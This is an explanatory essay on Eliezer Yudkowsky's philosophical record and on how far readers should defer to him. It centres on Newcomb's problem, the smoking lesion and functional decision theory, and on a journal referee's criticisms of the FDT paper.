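# Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical arguments: his record in decision theory and elsewhere, and how much deference it earns

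## Yudkowsky as a philosopher, deference, and Newcomb's problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that superhuman artificial intelligence would kill everyone on Earth. He has also written extensively about philosophy, including rational choice, consciousness, the interpretation of quantum mechanics and what people can infer from their own existence. Many of his readers have adopted these views almost entirely. Critics, including some academic philosophers, have found errors in his arguments, and a few tell readers to stop deferring to him.

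Matthew Adelstein, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), rejects deference to Yudkowsky about as completely as any critic. Adelstein was a philosophy student who had once read Yudkowsky "religiously". He changed his mind after noticing that Yudkowsky sounded persuasive on quantum physics, about which Adelstein knew nothing, but unreasonable on almost every subject Adelstein had studied. Adelstein now thinks that when Yudkowsky rejects the view of most experts on some question X, this gives him "virtually no evidence about X". That conclusion rests on one reader's experience, and it is only as reliable as his judgement on the subjects he checked. He says he knows much less about decision theory than about the philosophy of mind, and on decision theory he relies mostly on quotations from specialists.

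### A body of work outside the journals

Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Most of his philosophy dates from 2006 to 2009, when he wrote essays for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson, and then for LessWrong, a discussion site he founded in February 2009. MIRI collected more than 300 of the essays in a 2015 ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which readers usually call "the Sequences". His later work appeared mainly as MIRI reports. He has written chapters for academic collections and co-written papers for AI workshops, but has published very little in philosophy journals.

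Where Yudkowsky publishes matters to anyone trying to judge him from outside. When a philosopher submits a paper to a journal, anonymous specialists can hold it back until the author answers their objections. Blog essays draw comments, sometimes from the people they criticise, but commenters can't stop publication.

One shouldn't make too much of this. Philosophy journals publish papers that contradict each other, so a paper's acceptance does not show that its conclusion is true, and a good argument is no worse for appearing on a blog. But reviewers are fairly good at catching an author who misdescribes the position under attack or misses the standard reply to it. Newcomers have trouble spotting these mistakes because they have usually learned the opposing position from the essay that attacks it. Since Yudkowsky's arguments have had little ordinary peer review, an outsider has to rely on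 the scattered occasions when specialists addressed them in public.

### What it means to defer

Disputes about Yudkowsky often conflate three questions: whether his arguments are worth reading, whether his conclusions are true, and whether his holding a view gives anyone else a reason to hold it. Some people answer yes to one and no to another. Adelstein quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who ranks Yudkowsky among the ten people who most changed how he sees the universe, but also complains that Yudkowsky is overconfident and gives other smart people too little credence. These judgments are consistent, since a reader can learn a lot from an essay and still discount its author's confidence.

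To defer to someone is to move one's belief towards their view because they hold it, apart from the arguments they give. A reader who can't follow Yudkowsky's argument for a claim, but becomes more confident in it because he is confident, is deferring to him, while a reader who follows each step and ends up agreeing is not.

A person's belief is evidence for a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on some claim, and thinks Yudkowsky would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. If he endorses it, the reader should move to odds of two to one, or about 67%. If he would endorse it equally often either way, the reader should stay at 50%, however forcefully he states it. Adelstein's "virtually no evidence" amounts to saying that the two rates are nearly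 equal when Yudkowsky opposes the experts.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel, a more measured critic, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He still thought the arguments well worth reading. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had proved to be among the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard topic, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but answered that this is a different matter from whether Yudkowsky's credences (his degrees of confidence) deserve unusual weight. That distinction also applies to philosophy, but Garfinkel was writing about technological forecasts, so extending his verdict to philosophy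 would take further argument.

Garfinkel adds in a footnote that Yudkowsky isn't asking anyone to defer to him, has spent a huge amount of time explaining his reasons so that people can evaluate them, and has often worried aloud about excessive deference. This is a fair point in his favour, but Adelstein complains that Yudkowsky treats agreement with him on some disputed questions as a test of sanity. These descriptions could both be accurate. A writer can sincerely invite readers to check his reasoning while making disagreement look like incompetence, and the readers least able to check it will feel the implied charge of incompetence more than the invitation.

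### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the part of philosophy where Yudkowsky has offered a theory of his own, and it's hard to say whether that theory improves on its rivals without knowing what the rivals are. The subject concerns what it is rational to choose when one doesn't know how things will turn out. Its basic tool is expected utility. For each option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. A one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5, so it beats a certain $4. (Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. Treating a dollar as one unit of it keeps the sums simple.)

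Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that much. They disagree about which probabilities to use, as a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb in the 1960s shows. Donovan's lecture slides, *Causal vs. evidential decision theory* (2016), use a version with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The contents of the boxes can no longer change.

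| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that, once learned to have been done, gives the highest expected utility. It uses conditional probabilities: how likely is the million, given that I one-box? With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

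- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. With these prizes, it would still favour one-boxing if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The choice can't cause money to appear in or vanish from a closed box, so CDT uses the same probability for the million whichever way the player goes. Call it *p*:

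- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 for every value of *p*, as reading down each column of the table also shows. Adelstein, who leans towards CDT, illustrates the argument with a kind friend who could look into the boxes and would be certain to advise taking both.

The obvious objection to CDT, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?", is that one-boxers end up with more money. If a hundred people one-box and a hundred two-box, the one-boxers collect about $99 million between them and the two-boxers about $1.1 million. In *Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, a character named Causey has been sticking fingers into what look like ordinary electrical outlets, and a baffled visitor raises a similar objection.

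Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor set out to reward people it expected to one-box, and that someone facing an empty box never had a million within reach. Had that person one-boxed, they would have left with nothing. On this view, two-boxers are poorer because of what the predictor thought of them, and they did as well as they could with the boxes they got. One-boxers find it strange to accept this from a theory of rational choice, since the losses are foreseeable and happen to nearly everyone who follows it. They can also respond to the example of the peeking friend by pointing out that the predictor leaves the box empty for players disposed to follow the friend's advice to take both boxes.

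The two sides disagree about whether a good outcome should count in favor of a choice that is evidence for it but does not cause it. Both do the arithmetic correctly.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the usual reason for doubting EDT, which might look clearly best if Newcomb's problem were the only hard case. In this example, smoking is pleasant and does not cause cancer. Smokers still get cancer far more often than other people, because a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get it. Should someone who enjoys smoking, and who doesn't know whether they have the lesion, quit?

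With made-up numbers, suppose smoking adds 1,000 units of pleasure and cancer subtracts 1,000,000. Suppose also that 80% of smokers get cancer, compared with 10% of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking has an expected value of 1,000 − 800,000 = −799,000 and abstaining has one of −100,000, so the agent should abstain. But abstaining doesn't improve the agent's health, because they either already have the lesion or don't. It only gives them evidence that they are less likely to get cancer, and it deprives them of the pleasure of smoking. CDT treats the chance of cancer as fixed, so smoking comes out 1,000 units better.

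Many people who are drawn to one-boxing think EDT clearly gets this case wrong. Adelstein, for example, used to have the intuition that one should one-box, but gave it up when he considered the lesion. Newcomb's problem and the lesion case have the same structure. In each, something in the past influences or reflects the choice and also determines most of the payoff, while the tempting option adds a small, certain gain.

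EDT has a reply, which philosophers call the "tickle" defence. If the lesion works by giving people a craving, then someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT permits it. The defence works less well if the lesion influences the choice in a way people can't detect.

Many people want a decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. CDT, as usually understood, recommends smoking but also taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box but also not smoking, unless the tickle defence succeeds. Yudkowsky holds that one-boxing and smoking are both correct, and functional decision theory, which he developed with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, recommends both.

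### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is decent evidence of what philosophers think about Newcomb's problem. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 31% of the 1,071 who answered the Newcomb question favored one-boxing and 39% favored two-boxing. The rest chose options such as "undecided". The other 714 respondents, two in five, skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it to have a view, although LessWrong readers treat the puzzle as basic.

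Specialists favour taking two boxes much more strongly. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% (about 35 people) favoured two boxes and 21% (about 10) favoured one.

This could be because people who study the problem properly come to see that two-boxing is right, or because students who find the causal argument compelling are the ones who go on to become decision theorists. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post about the earlier 2009 survey, offers some support for the first explanation. Among 217 philosophy undergraduates, 40 chose one box and 35 chose two, while among 931 faculty members, 198 chose one and 292 chose two. But as the post points out, faculty have been through selection as well as training, so the survey results fit either explanation. The undergraduates also favoured one-boxing by only five people.

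Most decision theorists two-box, so anyone who defers to them will think Yudkowsky is wrong to one-box. Still, many academic philosophers one-box too, and doing so doesn't by itself make someone a crank. The survey shows less support for his view than it seems to, because it asked philosophers what they would choose and not why. Someone who one-boxes because of EDT may well refuse the cigarette in the lesion case, and so disagree with Yudkowsky about why one-boxing is right.

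## Functional decision theory and how it works

Yudkowsky wants one rule under which an agent takes a single box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the lesion case. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that rational agents can't consistently do both, because the two cases match point for point. Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, had challenged one-boxers to find a difference between such cases that matters to the choice.

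In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguished Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem by what people would do if they could decide early. A follower of CDT who could bind herself to take only one box before the predictor examined her would do so, because binding herself would cause the predictor to put the million in. She would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, since no resolution of hers affects whether she has the lesion. So the cases differ even by CDT's standards. (Yudkowsky's own example uses chewing gum and throat abscesses, because smoking does cause cancer in real life.) A causal theorist can accept all this and still two-box, on the grounds that an early resolution changes what goes into the box and a late choice doesn't. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the cases have different structures, and the argument supports that.

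He also tried a pair of puzzles on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. In the new puzzle, which he calls Newcomb's Soda, researchers give each person one of two drinks. One creates an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and whoever drinks it gets a million dollars after the study. The other creates a craving for vanilla and comes with no money. Anyone who then eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000, whichever drink they had. Choosing chocolate is therefore evidence that you will get the million, but it doesn't cause you to get it. Three of the friends one-boxed in Newcomb's problem, and all four chose vanilla. Yudkowsky admits that four people prove very little, but EDT recommends chocolate here, so the three one-boxers weren't following EDT.

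### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky discussed his theory on LessWrong before he had published an account of it. In a 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, he said that writing it up would take a long series of essays, and that he had higher priorities unless someone let him do a PhD thesis on it. One commenter compared him to an Einstein who asks for help with black holes before publishing general relativity. That August, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave up waiting and posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with some of his own. Six days later Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and his 2010 paper expanded on it in more than a hundred pages.

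According to timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever else that computation runs. Different machines or people can carry out the same computation separately, just as they can work out the same sum. If an exact copy of the agent faces the same choice, the agent should assume that the copy will decide the same way.

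TDT takes much of its formal method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and a way to calculate what would happen if someone set one variable directly. Yudkowsky kept this method and added points to the graph for the results of calculations. He also presented TDT as a formal version of Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike can cooperate without communicating.

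Yudkowsky also drew on Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), which had explored similar ideas and which he called marvelous. He later explained TDT to Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). Drescher replied that TDT seemed more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own attempts. His praise is meaningful because he had published on the same problems, although he was responding to a blog-length explanation.

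Yudkowsky wrote about timeless decision theory with great confidence. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he said that it solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature and, together with his other essays, completely settled the question of free will. The same post lists things the theory couldn't yet do.

One of them involved a puzzle called "counterfactual mugging", by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor. An honest, reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $1,000 had the coin landed heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $1,000. Anyone who expected to face many such coin flips would want to be a person who pays. But TDT starts from what the agent now knows, and the agent knows it can no longer win the million. Yudkowsky thought it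 was right to pay but said he had no general theory that gave that answer.

Dai's theory, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), does give it. Dai pictures the agent as a program whose input is all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, the program works out what would follow in every world that contains the program, including worlds that its observations seem to exclude. It then chooses the output with the best total. In the coin case, it gives heads and tails equal weight. A policy of paying loses $1,000 half the time and gains $1,000,000 the other half, for an average gain of $499,500, so the program pays even after seeing heads. Yudkowsky acknowledged within days that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems.

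Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) built on two ideas from this work. The first, policy selection, means choosing a plan that assigns an action to each possible observation. The second, logical counterfactuals, concerns what would follow if a calculation had a different result.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, combined these ideas under a new name. They prefer a version of functional decision theory (FDT) that chooses policies, as UDT does, but for simplicity they write most of the paper in terms of single acts. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. They name Dai, Drescher, David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn as people who had explored similar ideas, and they note that philosophers have known since the 1970s that an agent could do better than both CDT and EDT.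 They claim as their own a single simple rule for doing so, which they write in the same notation as CDT and EDT.

### Two calculators

The theory depends on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent when they both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not either causes the other. For example, if two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, an observer can be nearly sure that the other does too. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the answer to the same sum.

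Yudkowsky argues that a common physical cause, such as the factory that made both calculators, doesn't fully explain why we expect their displays to agree. Suppose you inspect both machines completely before they start, and both are set to multiply 678 by 987. You haven't done the multiplication, but you know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once you have observed all the common causes, your remaining uncertainty about one machine should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. That would imply a 50% chance that the displays disagree, when anyone would expect them to match. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another point, standing for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. He offers this point only as a way to represent what the observer doesn't know, not as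 a claim that numbers physically act on the machines.

Subjunctive dependence requires more than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink had the Paris one been green. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown a different result.

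Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to choices by treating a person's way of deciding as a function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. A good predictor has a model of that function, so the prediction and the choice are like the two displays. A lesion contains no such model, so although it may be correlated with smoking, it doesn't depend on the outcome of the smoker's deliberation.

### The formula

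Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as follows:

- EDT(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

"Argmax" means "pick the available action *a* that makes the following quantity largest". That quantity is E(*V*), the outcome's expected value to the agent. The vertical bar means "supposing that". *P* is the agent's set of probabilities, *x* is what she has observed, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. In CDT the graph shows only causal dependence, while in FDT it also shows which things depend on the results of calculations. ACT and OBS are variables for what the agent physically does and sees. Pearl's "do" sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and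 leaves the rest alone.

All three are the same to the left of the bar and differ in what the agent supposes when she weighs an option. Under EDT, she supposes she has learned that she did *a*, and adjusts all her beliefs to fit. Under CDT, she supposes that something outside her made her body do *a*, so only the effects of the movement change. Under FDT, she supposes that her decision procedure returned *a*, so whatever depends on that output changes too, including accurate predictions of it.

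FDT also handles observations differently from CDT. In the CDT formula, the agent conditions on "OBS = *x*", taking what she has seen as a fact about the situation. In the FDT formula, *x* appears only inside the inner FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), where it specifies that she is setting the output her procedure returns on input *x*. This makes no difference in the standard Newcomb problem, but it changes the answer in the hitchhiker case below.

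The underlined occurrence of FDT inside its own definition is only a name in the agent's model for an answer she hasn't worked out yet. She can use the name without knowing the answer, much as one can write "6288 + 1048" before adding it up, so the definition need not be circular even though FDT appears on both sides. But a function has only one output for a given input, so all but one of the agent's suppositions about the output are mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and FDT needs some way to evaluate counterpossibles.

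In most everyday decisions, the three formulas give the same answer. They give different answers when something is correlated with the agent's action but not caused by it, such as an earlier prediction of what she will do.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

Yudkowsky describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which it is clear how the predictor works. Andy is a mind that runs on a computer. After he arrives at 7 a.m., the experimenters copy him and his surroundings, let the copy choose, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. The copy has heard the same recorded instructions and has no way to tell that it is the copy. If Andy follows FDT, he reasons like this:

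1. He draws a graph with one point for the output of his decision procedure. Arrows run from it to his own act and to the copy's act, and another runs from the copy's act to the contents of the box.
2. He sets the output to "one box". In that scenario the copy took one box, the experimenters filled it, and he leaves with $1,000,000.
3. He sets the output to "two boxes". Now the copy took both, the opaque box is empty, and he leaves with $1,000.
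4. He compares the two results and takes one box.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are the same as EDT's, $990,000 and $11,000.

If Andy followed CDT, he would imagine changing his own act but not the copy's, as if the same program could give two different answers when run twice on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same mistake in the argument that two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever the box contains. They say that comparing one-boxing with two-boxing while holding the prediction constant is like imagining that a working calculator answers 3159 to 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold constant the link between choice and prediction, two-boxing loses. Saying that two-boxing "dominates" therefore can't settle the dispute, because the two theories differ on what to hold constant.

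They also consider an agent who is almost sure that she will one-box, and so almost sure that the box is full. She still doesn't grab the extra $1,000 at the last moment, because when she imagines doing so, she imagines her decision procedure returning "two boxes", and in that scenario the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty. She thinks it makes no sense to imagine a different choice without also imagining that a good predictor expected it, but she doesn't think her choice sends a signal back in time.

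### The smoking lesion

The graph for the lesion case has an arrow from the decision procedure's output to the act of smoking, but none to the lesion or the cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" or "refrain" therefore does not change the chance of cancer, and functional decision theory recommends smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares go through the details because the lesion affects what the agent wants, by making people love smoking. In their version, people with the lesion have a 99% chance of fatal cancer and people without it have a 1% chance. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 to those who love it. The agent doesn't know which tastes she has. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion. If she has it, her expected value is $10,000, plus $1,000 if she smokes. If she doesn't, different desires determine what she does, and the decision she is now making has no effect.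 Smoking therefore has the higher expected value, by *p* × $1,000.

The paper recommends that philosophers stop using this dilemma, despite its fame, because it requires an agent who can't tell what she likes. It is also unfair to EDT, since in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear.

They instead offer, among other examples, a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes the agent's brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose a follower of EDT believes that she nearly always takes the $1. To her, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, which would leave her $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be correct. Followers of CDT and FDT ignore the correlation and take the $100. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here,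 because the agent has no craving to notice.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

FDT has agreed with one rival or the other so far, but it disagrees with both in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 once they arrive and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will pay. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and both are entirely selfish. Once she is safe in the city, should she pay?

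A follower of CDT refuses to pay, because the rescue is in the past and paying can only cost her $1,000. A follower of EDT also refuses. She already knows she is alive, so paying would only be evidence of a smaller bank balance. In the desert, both know they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

In the FDT formula, *x* is now "I am in the city". The agent doesn't take her rescue for granted when she compares options. She asks what would follow if her procedure, on finding itself in the city, returned "pay", and what would follow if it returned "refuse":

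- Pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010
- Refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So she pays. With these stakes, paying comes out ahead as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Strangely, the agent is already standing in the city, yet when she considers refusing to pay, she gives 99% of the weight to a scenario in which she died in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and compare it with a version of Newcomb's problem, taken from Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since the player can see the million, and most people agree, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

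They argue that this is the hitchhiker problem again. In each case, someone gives a million dollars' worth of benefit only to people who will later give up $1,000 they could easily keep. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, perhaps because cash in a glass box is vivid, or because cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal. The authors put little trust in intuitions that change with the story. Their argument challenges anyone who thinks selfish prudence requires paying the driver, but it won't move someone who thinks that paying is morally right and that keeping the money is the selfish choice in both cases.

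### The case for the theory

The hitchhiker would be rescued under CDT if she could sign a binding contract in the desert. Followers of CDT and EDT would both choose to commit in advance to pay, or to leave the $1,000 in the transparent box. But commitments take foresight and often cost money, and sometimes no contract is available. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it's rational to commit to an act, it's rational to do it without the commitment, and that FDT agents act as they would have committed to act.

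Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT doesn't, because someone who follows it and expects to meet predictors in future will, if she can, change herself so that she no longer follows it in those cases. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and say a rational person can want to stop deciding the way she does. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a procedure rational if, by its own standards, its users should replace it as soon as possible.

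Another argument against EDT is that its followers would sometimes pay to avoid free information, though economists generally assume that a fully rational agent never expects such information to hurt her. An EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If she sees a full box, she will take both boxes, and the predictor, who knows this, won't fill it. If she can't see, she will take one box and probably get rich. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, since she leaves the $1,000 behind whether or not she can see.

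They use a problem called Death in Damascus to argue that CDT has trouble even when no one rewards one-boxers. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be wherever she is. Fleeing costs $1,000. Under FDT she stays and saves the money. Under CDT, once she expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, and once she expects to flee, Damascus does. Suppose she can also pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give her a 50% chance of keeping a life worth $1,000,000. They say a follower of CDT turns it down, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so thinks she already has at least an even chance of surviving.

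They think the other arguments for FDT get their force from the amount of utility its agents achieve. FDT agents get the million from Newcomb's predictor and the lift from the driver. The advantage extends to groups. Suppose ten people each have to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Ten followers of CDT who know each other's reasoning will probably stay at home. Ten followers of FDT will see that they are all reasoning about the same problem in the same way, and vote. The authors suggest that you would want someone you love to follow FDT rather than any other decision theory, and that it would be odd to hide the correct theory from your daughter in case it ruined her.

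Defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's problem is rigged to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could rig a problem to favour any rule, even one that always picks the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they reason, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. In 2017 they said they knew of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, though critics have since offered cases where they think it plainly does.

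### What the authors leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is on weaker foundations than CDT. Pearl explained how to work out causal relations from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence. The FDT formula therefore works only if somebody supplies a correct graph, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can represent such graphs satisfactorily. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein had tried one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They expect some workable method exists, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and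 people manage to think about how others would have predicted them.

They also lack a precise definition of a fair problem. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while CDT agents might win. The game seems unfair to her, even though its outcomes depend only on what people do. The natural remedy is to compare her result with that of a CDT agent in a game built around a copy of *him*, but the authors don't know how to construct such equivalent games in general. Without a definition, their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem rests on the examples they have tried. They haven't proved that FDT is the best possible theory, and they say they don't yet know how to define "best" formally.

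## The journal rejection and the reception by academic philosophers

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory. In 2018 one of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, published part of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He said he had recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revisions.

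Schwarz is a philosopher who works on decision theory and favours CDT. He calls many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems", but says he has always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory. His account is that of one referee, and he doesn't name the journal. Some of the wording he quotes differs from the public version of the paper, so he probably read another draft.

Schwarz's reasons for disbelieving FDT are separate from his reasons for not recommending the paper. He disbelieves FDT partly because he finds its advice absurd in cases such as blackmail, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also doubts that FDT's followers do better overall. He didn't count any of this against publication, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in papers that journals do publish.

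### The referee's objections

Schwarz thinks a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly placed in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thinks this one met only the first of these standards.

One of Schwarz's complaints is that the paper keeps changing what it asks the agent to suppose. If the opaque box in Newcomb's problem happens to be empty, then in ordinary English, you would get nothing if you took only that box. Schwarz says that much of the paper claims you would get a million. On that reading, FDT is a version of CDT, as several of CDT's leading defenders define it, combined with a surprising claim about English that needs an argument. Elsewhere the paper asks the agent to suppose instead that FDT *recommends* taking one box, in which case a good predictor would probably have filled it.

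These two instructions aren't always interchangeable. If FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, a blackmailer who can predict this will probably leave you alone, so you never get the chance to refuse. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to use the second instruction throughout. In the public version, the formula follows it, but the prose still switches between the two. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares define expected utility by what would happen if the agent carried out an action. A careful reader can work out what they mean from the formula, so the fault is in the exposition, and they could have fixed it.

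Their use of a theorem by James Joyce is harder to fix. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. This gives decision theorists a reason to accept their rules without relying on intuitions about strange cases. Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both CDT and EDT, because it leaves open how an agent should work out what would follow from an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say it covers FDT too, because FDT differs only in how the agent works this out.

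Schwarz doubts this because the theorem has two conditions that FDT seems to violate. The agent's probabilities must stay coherent when she supposes an act, and she must then be certain of that act. The first condition may fail because FDT requires her to suppose something mathematically impossible. The second fails more plainly in the blackmail case, where supposing that FDT outputs "refuse" makes it likely that she never gets the chance to refuse. The public version quotes Joyce on how general his theorem is, but the authors don't check these conditions. Perhaps someone could prove a similar theorem about the outputs of decision procedures, but that would be new work. Schwarz thinks the paper didn't need a theorem, and objects because the authors claimed to have one.

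Schwarz also found mistakes in what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the rival theories. They claim that a follower of EDT who is certain she will take $1 must take it, even if she could have $100 instead, because she gives taking the $100 zero probability and so can't calculate what to expect if she does. Schwarz replies that many people have argued that the probabilities she needs can be defined, and that even if they can't, it doesn't follow that the $1 is better. In the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that EDT ignores any act with zero probability, which a defender of EDT needn't accept. Their cosmic-ray example avoids this problem because the agent leaves a small chance that she will take the $100.

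Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT, like FDT, requires people to imagine something impossible. Under CDT, they say, you imagine your body taking one box while your decision procedure still outputs taking two. Schwarz objects that causal theorists instead imagine that you decided to take one box and the prediction stayed the same. He seems to be right about ordinary predictors, who can be wrong. His answer is less convincing in a case like Andy's, where the predictor runs an exact copy of the player. But computers malfunction, so even there it isn't mathematically impossible for the player and the copy to choose differently.

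Schwarz complains that the authors discuss only Pearl's comparatively sketchy version of CDT and ignore the detailed ones by philosophers such as David Lewis. They say in a footnote that any version will agree with their conclusions if it treats the same things as independent of each other. This is a reasonable defence of their examples, but a weaker one of their general claims about what causal theorists imagine. Schwarz also says they write as though everyone agrees that CDT and EDT both fail. But supporters of each theory have published answers to the standard counterexamples, and Schwarz knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

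Another objection is to the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals on fair problems, meaning those where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in this sense, because the player's winnings also depend on what is already in the box. Schwarz sees a reading of "fair" on which FDT usually does better, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. The claim therefore can't persuade someone who doesn't already accept FDT's view of what depends on what.

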